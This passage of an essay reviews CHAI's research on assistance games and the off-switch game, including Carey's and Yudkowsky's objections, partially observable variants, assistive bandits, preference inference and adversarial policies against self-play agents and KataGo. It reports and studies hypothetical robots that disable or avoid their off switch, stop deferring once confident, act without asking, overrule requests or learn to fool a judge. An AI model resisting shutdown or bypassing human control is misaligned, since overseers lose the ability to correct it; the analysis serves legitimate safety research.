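The model also ends after one decision, and the off switch is the robot's only way to learn about U. Rohin Shah pointed out in his newsletter on the book that in a longer game, a robot might disable the switch, do nothing risky, and watch the human until it understood why they had wanted to press the switch. Shah did not think this would be a catastrophe, since the robot would stay passive until it knew how to help. He was more worried about a robot that becomes confident in the wrong reward function.

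### Carey's objection: the robot may be wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example of such a robot. It chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a sign error in the robot's code makes it score the −50 outcome as +54. A robot with the error takes the risky action whatever the human tells it. The −50 outcome therefore occurs in 5% of games, which lowers the average score across all games by 2.5. The highest possible score in a game is 2, so the human's average score is negative under any strategy.

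Adding an off switch does not help, because the faulty robot calculates that both possible outcomes of the risky action are good and so has no incentive to obey. The earlier theorem does not apply, because it assumes the robot's beliefs about the reward are correct. Carey, whose research MIRI supported, argues that this defeats the purpose of an off switch, which people need most when everything else has failed.

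Carey then hard-coded the robot to obey a shutdown command. The human could earn 0.9 on average, getting 1 from a sound robot and 0 from a faulty one. But if the faulty robot could avoid the place where the human could give the command, it did. A large reward for shutting down made even a sound robot shut down. Carey also tried a reward meant to make the robot indifferent to shutdown. This worked when avoiding the switch left the robot slightly worse off, but failed when avoiding it left the robot slightly better off.

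Carey recommends a small, separate shutdown module with code simple enough for people to verify, in a system that has no reason to remove it. He thinks this is feasible but does not say how to build it.

CHAI largely concedes the objection. In the 2020 progress report, Russell and his staff call the off-switch game a "partial solution". They write that a system with a misspecified prior (wrong starting beliefs) could become certain that it knows people's preferences perfectly and then resist shutdown. They still believe the paper has "taken a bite out of" the problem, partly because researchers can now discuss which of its assumptions hold. This is a fair assessment, but the same report's overview states without qualification that machines built on the new model "allow themselves to be switched off". Russell (2022) repeated that sentence in *CHAI Progress Report*.

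### Yudkowsky's objection: the robot may finish learning

Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI raised a related problem, which Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes. The robot defers because the human knows something about the reward that the robot doesn't. It may do even better than by deferring if it observes people until it has learned all it can, and after that it has no reason to defer. In the table above, such a robot moves from the second row to the third or fourth.

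Shah replies that this is harmful only if the robot has learned the wrong thing. If it started with reasonable beliefs, then by the time it has nothing left to learn, it should know that people want to be happy and do not want to die. Letting it act on that knowledge should turn out well. Shah considers it "quite a strong claim" to say that people cannot give a machine even reasonable starting beliefs.

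Yudkowsky's side can answer that they want a machine to accept correction in case this learning goes wrong, so assuming that the learning goes right doesn't help. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the worry with an AI system that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favorite color and is uncertain only about which color that is.

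According to Shah, Russell's answer in the book is that a machine should never give any hypothesis about human preferences zero probability. It could start with simple hypotheses and add more complicated ones when the simple ones explained people's behavior badly. It might eventually fall back on a "universal prior", which gives some probability to every hypothesis that a computer program can express. Shah thinks this could work in principle, but that the calculation may be too large for any real computer and that it is unclear how the method would handle preferences that change over time. Russell wants more research on both problems.

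The proposal seems weaker than it sounds for two other reasons. First, any probability above zero makes a robot wait for a human who never errs, but real people do err, and the third row of the table shows how little error it takes for a nearly certain robot to stop waiting. Second, Carey's robot gave proper weight to both values of θ. The bug was in the code that turned θ into a score, so a wider range of hypotheses would help only if it included the possibility of such bugs.

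Shah mentions that the approach can also fail if the robot misreads the evidence. A comment under *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* gives the example of an AI system convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream. When the person asks for chocolate, the system might decide that they have a bias against admitting their real preference. More evidence of the same kind would not help, because the system would explain it away too.

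### When the AI knows things the human doesn't

Carey and Yudkowsky worry about robots with wrong beliefs. CHAI researchers later found that a robot with correct beliefs may also bypass the switch. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped the assumption that the human knows everything the AI system knows. In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI system knows whether the deletion code is old or new. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

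| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI system always waits, the person does best by allowing the code on version 2.0 and stopping it on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. The pair do better, averaging 7/4, if the AI system runs old code without asking and waits only when the code is new. The gain comes from running old code on version 1.0, where it is worth 3. A person who was always asked would have stopped it, because they could not tell it from new code that would crash the computer. Neither player is irrational or mistaken, and the AI system is acting in the person's interest, but half the time the person gets no chance to stop it.

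Giving the person more information can make the AI system wait less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the AI system always waits if the person sees only the first digit of the version number. If the person sees the full number, the best strategy is for the AI system to run one type of code without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but the person has less control. Letting the two exchange limited messages can have the same effect.

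Garber and colleagues find that always waiting is again an optimal strategy if the human knows everything the AI system knows, or if the AI system can tell the human all of it. This condition is hard to meet when the machine is much more capable than its user. They also assume that the human is rational, that asking carries no penalty and that the game lasts one round, so real cases could be harder.

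### From small games to Minecraft

For years researchers could solve assistance games only in small worlds with about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to the building game Minecraft, where an assistant that can't see the plan helps someone build a house. The building space measures 11 by 10 by 10 blocks and allows more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Both players gain a point for each correct change to a block and lose one for each wrong change.

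A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, failed at this. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. It did slightly better when the researchers rewarded it only for its own blocks, but they warn that this reward could be dangerous because the assistant might gain by stopping the human from building.

Their own algorithm separates working out the goal from choosing actions. A neural network predicts the finished house and the human's next action, and a search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, uses these predictions to plan. The assistant also needs a model of how people build. The best model combined planning with imitation of five people, whom the researchers recorded over 18 sessions.

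With this simulated human, the assistant built 26% of the house and cut the human's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper built about 3%. Sixteen people then built houses with each assistant and rated its helpfulness out of five. They gave the new assistant 3.1 on average, the imitator 1.7 and a human expert 4.0. Participants particularly liked how the new assistant learned from corrections. After someone removed one wrong block, it often removed others like it.

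This is good evidence that assistance games can work with far more goals than before. It is much weaker evidence about safety, because the researchers measured helpfulness and did not test whether the assistant would accept being switched off. They also gave the assistant the correct scoring rule and left only the plan of the house unknown, so Carey's kind of error could not arise. They did not compare the assistant with one trained by full reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots to give answers that people rate highly.

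In 2025, applying the method to large language models was still a proposal. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest treating each chat message as an action and a description of the user's task as the hidden goal. One language model would play the user, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. This training would give the assistant an incentive to ask questions when a request was unclear, and less incentive to deceive the user, because the judge would have the real task description. The assistant might still learn to fool the judge, and if the judge misinterpreted the task, the assistant would again be trained on a wrong objective.

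## What did CHAI's papers of 2019 find?

The assistance game of 2016 assumes a human who knows what they want, acts sensibly and lets the robot watch. Much of CHAI's research in 2019 dealt with people who are still finding out what they like, who make systematic mistakes, or who have left before the robot can watch them. CHAI researchers also worked on safety questions that have little to do with assistance games, such as whether an opponent can trick a strong game-playing program.

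### Helping someone who is still learning

People often don't know what they want until they have tried it. Someone rearranging a desk may go through several layouts, and a robot could mistake a layout they are only trying out for one they prefer. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) studied how a robot could help someone who is still learning what they want.

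The multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines, is a standard problem in the theory of learning. Each round, a player pulls one of several arms, each of which pays out with its own unknown probability. The player learns about an unfamiliar arm by pulling it, but may waste a round. Researchers score the player by regret, the reward lost by not pulling the best arm every time.

In the assistive version, the human asks for an arm and the robot pulls that arm or a different one. The human sees the payoff, but the robot sees only the requests. If the human already knows the best arm and sometimes slips, the robot can pull the arm requested most often. If the human is still learning which arm is best, the same rule can fail permanently. Suppose a mediocre arm pays out a few times early on. The human keeps asking for it, the robot concludes from the repeated requests that it is the best, and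 neither of them tries the better arm again.

People who learn better on their own are not always easier for a robot to help. In a crude strategy called "win-stay, lose-shift", the human sticks with an arm that has just paid out and otherwise switches at random. A human who plays this way alone never settles on the best arm. But the robot can infer from each request whether the last pull paid out, so it ends up knowing everything the human has seen. With the robot's help, this strategy had an average regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best player without help.

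The experiments used simulated humans, four arms and 50 rounds. The table gives the change in total reward when a robot helped.

| How the simulated human chooses | Robot knows the human's strategy | Robot assumes the human already knows the best arm |
|---|---|---|
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Upper credible limit: favors arms that could plausibly be very good | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Epsilon-greedy: takes the best arm so far, but picks at random 10% of the time | +2.13 | −3.95 |
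| Thompson sampling: picks each arm as often as it seems likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Gittins index: close to perfect play | −0.71 | −1.50 |

A robot that wrongly assumed the human knew the best arm left four of the five humans worse off than having no robot at all. The epsilon-greedy human benefited only from a robot trained for that strategy. This is a serious problem in practice because nobody knows which strategy a real person is using. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021) extended the model to people who dislike unpredictable payoffs, but presented this only as a "stepping stone" toward more complex behavior.

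### Telling biases from preferences

Russell's blundering chess player presumably wanted to win, but the same moves would fit someone who wanted to lose and played well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the problem is general. They divide a person into a reward function and a "planner", meaning whatever turns wants into actions, biases included. For any behavior and any reward function, some planner connects the two. Three odd explanations always fit:

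- the person wants nothing in particular and would act this way regardless;
- the person is rational, and all they want is to do exactly what they do;
- the person is perfectly irrational and always does what they least want.

Watching for longer does not help, because each explanation already predicts every action. When explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails too, because the odd explanations are little longer than a description of the behavior itself, while a realistic account of someone's wants and biases is longer. The realistic account also has a mirror image of about the same length, in which the person wants the opposite and acts against those wants. This part of the argument is less rigorous than the proof, since the length of a description depends on the programming language. But Armstrong and Mindermann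 seem right that a machine needs some assumption about human rationality that it cannot get from watching people.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, tested whether modest assumptions would be enough to learn a person's biases. Their example is a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but a robot unaware of this bias might conclude that the student likes losing sleep.

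The researchers assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the robot knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks or that the person is close to rational. In the first version, a neural network learned how the person moved around a grid in the tasks with known rewards. The researchers then froze the network and adjusted the unknown rewards until its predictions matched the person's moves. In the second version, the network first learned to imitate a rational planner, and the researchers then adjusted the network and the rewards together.

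The researchers tested this on 12 kinds of simulated people, including shortsighted and overconfident ones. Six of the kinds also acted partly at random. The score is the share of the maximum reward that a robot would earn by pursuing the rewards it had inferred.

| Method | Average over all 12 | Rational person | Rational person with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network assumes a rational person | 67% | 87% | 9% |
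| Network assumes a rational person with noise | 80% | 74% | 91% |
| Network learns the bias, some goals known | 90% | 87% | 91% |
| Network learns the bias, person assumed near-rational | 86% | 89% | 91% |
| Network learns the bias, neither assumption | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Exact planner assumes a rational person | 72% | 98% | 9% |

Without either assumption, the robot learned almost nothing, as the impossibility proof would suggest. Shah and colleagues conclude that learning biases helps, but that the inaccuracy of neural networks as planners "dwarfed" the benefit. Their figures only partly support this. The exact planner beats the networks when people are biased but not noisy. When people are noisy, it sometimes scores below 10%, and its overall average is well below that of both successful learning methods. Real people are presumably both noisy and biased, so learning looks more promising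 than Shah and colleagues conclude. An exact planner designed to account for noise might have done better still, but they report no result for one.

It is also unclear where the known goals would come from. One outside reviewer of the year's safety research doubted that people's behavior could ever be a reliable reference, because people are often least rational about what matters most to them, such as love.

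Biases can also make a person's preferences easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of someone standing near a hole with a reward on either side. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward they prefer, so a robot learns nothing about their preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals the preference if the robot knows the person is an optimist.

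### Reading preferences from a room

People forget to mention most of what they want because the world around them already satisfies it. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that a robot could infer some of these unstated preferences from the state in which people have left their surroundings.

In the main example of "Preferences Implicit in the State of the World", Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door. The shortest path runs through a vase, which her instruction doesn't mention. But Alice has been walking around the room, and the vase is still intact. Suppose the robot initially thinks she is equally likely to care about the vase or not, and that the probability she would have knocked it over by now is 80% if she doesn't care and 5% if she does. After seeing the intact vase, the robot should raise the probability that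 she cares from 50% to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.20), or about 83%.

The actual algorithm compares many possible reward functions. For each one, θ, it calculates how likely Alice would be to leave the room in its present state, s₀, by adding up the probabilities of all the paths τ that she could have taken to get there:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ).

"Preferences Implicit in the State of the World" finds the reward function that makes the present state most likely. The robot then maximizes a weighted sum of that reward and the reward specified in its instructions.

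Shah and colleagues tested the obvious alternative, which is to penalize the robot for changing anything. In a room with a moving toy train, the robot smashed the train to keep it in one place. With a subtler penalty, for making states of the world unreachable, the robot left the train intact. But neither penalty worked when the robot had to use up a battery to keep the train running and hadn't been told to keep it running. The new algorithm handled both cases. In another room, a robot using it saw two apples in a basket and picked more without being instructed to.

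When the vase stood far from any route Alice was likely to take, the new algorithm broke it, though both penalties protected it. If even a careless Alice had only a 1% chance of breaking the vase, the robot learns almost nothing from finding it intact, and the probability stays near 50%. The algorithm succeeded when the robot didn't know where Alice had started, because some of the possible starting points would have taken her past the vase.

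These experiments all used small grids, where the robot knew exactly how the world worked and the researchers had chosen which features it should consider. The idea also has limits that better engineering would not remove. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019) point out in *Learning preferences by looking at the world* that a robot that finds a messy room will not infer that Alice wants it clean. It also would not learn that people want oxygen in the atmosphere, since people did not put it there. Missing that preference hardly matters for a household robot, but it would matter for something like Russell's imagined climate-control system.

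*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) removed some of the restrictions. Its algorithm learns to simulate backward from the present and to identify which features matter. Given a small number of observed states, it achieved "fairly good performance" on tasks with simulated robots. The paper still concludes that such information can reduce human supervision but not replace it.

### Cooking with people

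AI systems have become very strong at competitive games through self-play. Carroll, Shah and colleagues argued in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) that this success would not carry over to cooperation. In a competitive game, an AI system that expects a perfect opponent does better than planned when the opponent makes a mistake. In one of their examples, it gets 7 points instead of the expected 3. In a cooperative game, a system that expects a perfect partner may choose a plan worth 8 points and get only 1 when the partner makes a mistake.

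"On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination" tested agents in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and plate and serve it for 20 points. For each of five kitchens, the researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people and trained two imitation models on separate halves of the data. One model served as a training partner for a new agent, and the other stood in for a human in the tests. Agents trained by self-play or within a population of other agents did very well with copies of themselves and much worse with the stand-in. The agent trained with a human model did much better with the stand-in.

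The researchers then recruited 60 people online, and each played all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agent trained with a human model scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about the same as the best of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in simulation, probably because real people adapt. In one kitchen, they learned to step out of the way of a self-play agent that kept to its usual route. In another, a self-play agent used only one of the two pots and stood waiting for its soup while its partner filled the other.

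This is better evidence than simulation alone, though it does not show that an agent needs data about people. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the imitation model may have helped only because it was less predictable than a self-play partner. They think this is unlikely because training with a varied population did not help. They also trained a separate agent for each kitchen, and suggest that one agent trained on many kitchens might have to learn more general habits. A human model can also hurt performance, as it did when a planning program that relied on a slightly wrong one got stuck in loops.

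Later researchers have followed both routes. In *Learning to Coordinate with Humans using Action Features*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022) built agents that could coordinate with people without any human training data, by using natural links between actions and meanings, such as holding up three fingers to ask for three objects. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) varied the layouts used in training. In all five test layouts, agents worked better with a simulated human when training layouts were judged by the pair's score rather than by its shortfall from the best possible score. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) again emphasizes learning how people behave, and includes experiments with people. Laidlaw's Minecraft assistant of 2025 also trained with a model of human players.

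### Beating a strong player by lying down

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) showed in *Adversarial Policies* that self-play isn't safe even in competitive games, though Carroll's argument might suggest otherwise. They trained new opponents to beat simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play. The new opponents could play against a robot any number of times but could not inspect or change its network.

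In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. The usual blocker won 47% of the time, and a new one won 86% of the time with less than 3% as much training as the runner had received. The new blocker fell to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why the runner fell, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from it. The blinded runner beat the new blocker 99% of the time, although it did worse against the usual one. Seeing the strange posture had caused the falls. Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games, so strangeness alone wasn't enough. Unlike the robot in the off-switch theorem, a trained neural network isn't guaranteed to do at least as well on average when it has more information.

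The attack didn't always work. In sumo wrestling, where falling means losing, it did worse than ordinary opponents against two of three victims. It was also weak against four-legged robots, whose simpler bodies gave it less to manipulate. Retraining the runner cut the blocker's win rate to about 10%, but a new blocker trained against the improved runner won at least as often as the original. The new blocker physically tripped the runner, so the retraining may have stopped the runner from getting confused.

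Tony Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) tested whether the weakness would disappear in much stronger systems. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, they attacked KataGo, one of the best Go programs, and won more than 97% of games against it when it played at superhuman settings. Amateurs could beat their program, but it led KataGo into serious blunders. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help, and training KataGo against the attack did not remove the weakness. This is one of the most important results to come out of CHAI's 2019 work because it shows that a system can be far better than people on average and still fail badly against someone looking for its mistakes.

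### How much of the work was about assistance games?

Russell's 2020 progress report classes three of these five papers as work on assistance games: the bandit paper, the study of biases and the *Overcooked* paper. This is generous, because only the bandit paper has the full structure of an assistance game, in which the machine has to find out what the human wants. In that paper, the human doesn't know the reward at the start either. In *Overcooked*, both cooks already know that the goal is to make soup. In the study of biases, the robot infers rewards from finished demonstrations, so the person has no chance to teach it. The person can't teach the robot in the vase paper either. All four papers are still relevant to the new model, which depends on machines understanding what people do. Gleave's paper belongs to a separate line of work on the reliability of AI systems, and Russell lists it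 among research that overlaps with the concerns of the wider field.

CHAI's other work that year was similarly varied. Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan, in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, proved that when a robot is unsure whether someone is trying to teach it, it is safer to assume that they are not. David Bourgin and colleagues made neural networks better at predicting human decisions by training them first on the predictions of psychological theories and then on real decisions. Andrew Critch proved that programs able to read each other's code can cooperate even with limited computing power, a result about how machines interact with each other rather than with a user. The imitation learning library was a general tool for other researchers.

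None of these projects tested whether a machine would let someone switch it off, and the robot in the bandit paper helps people partly by overruling their requests.
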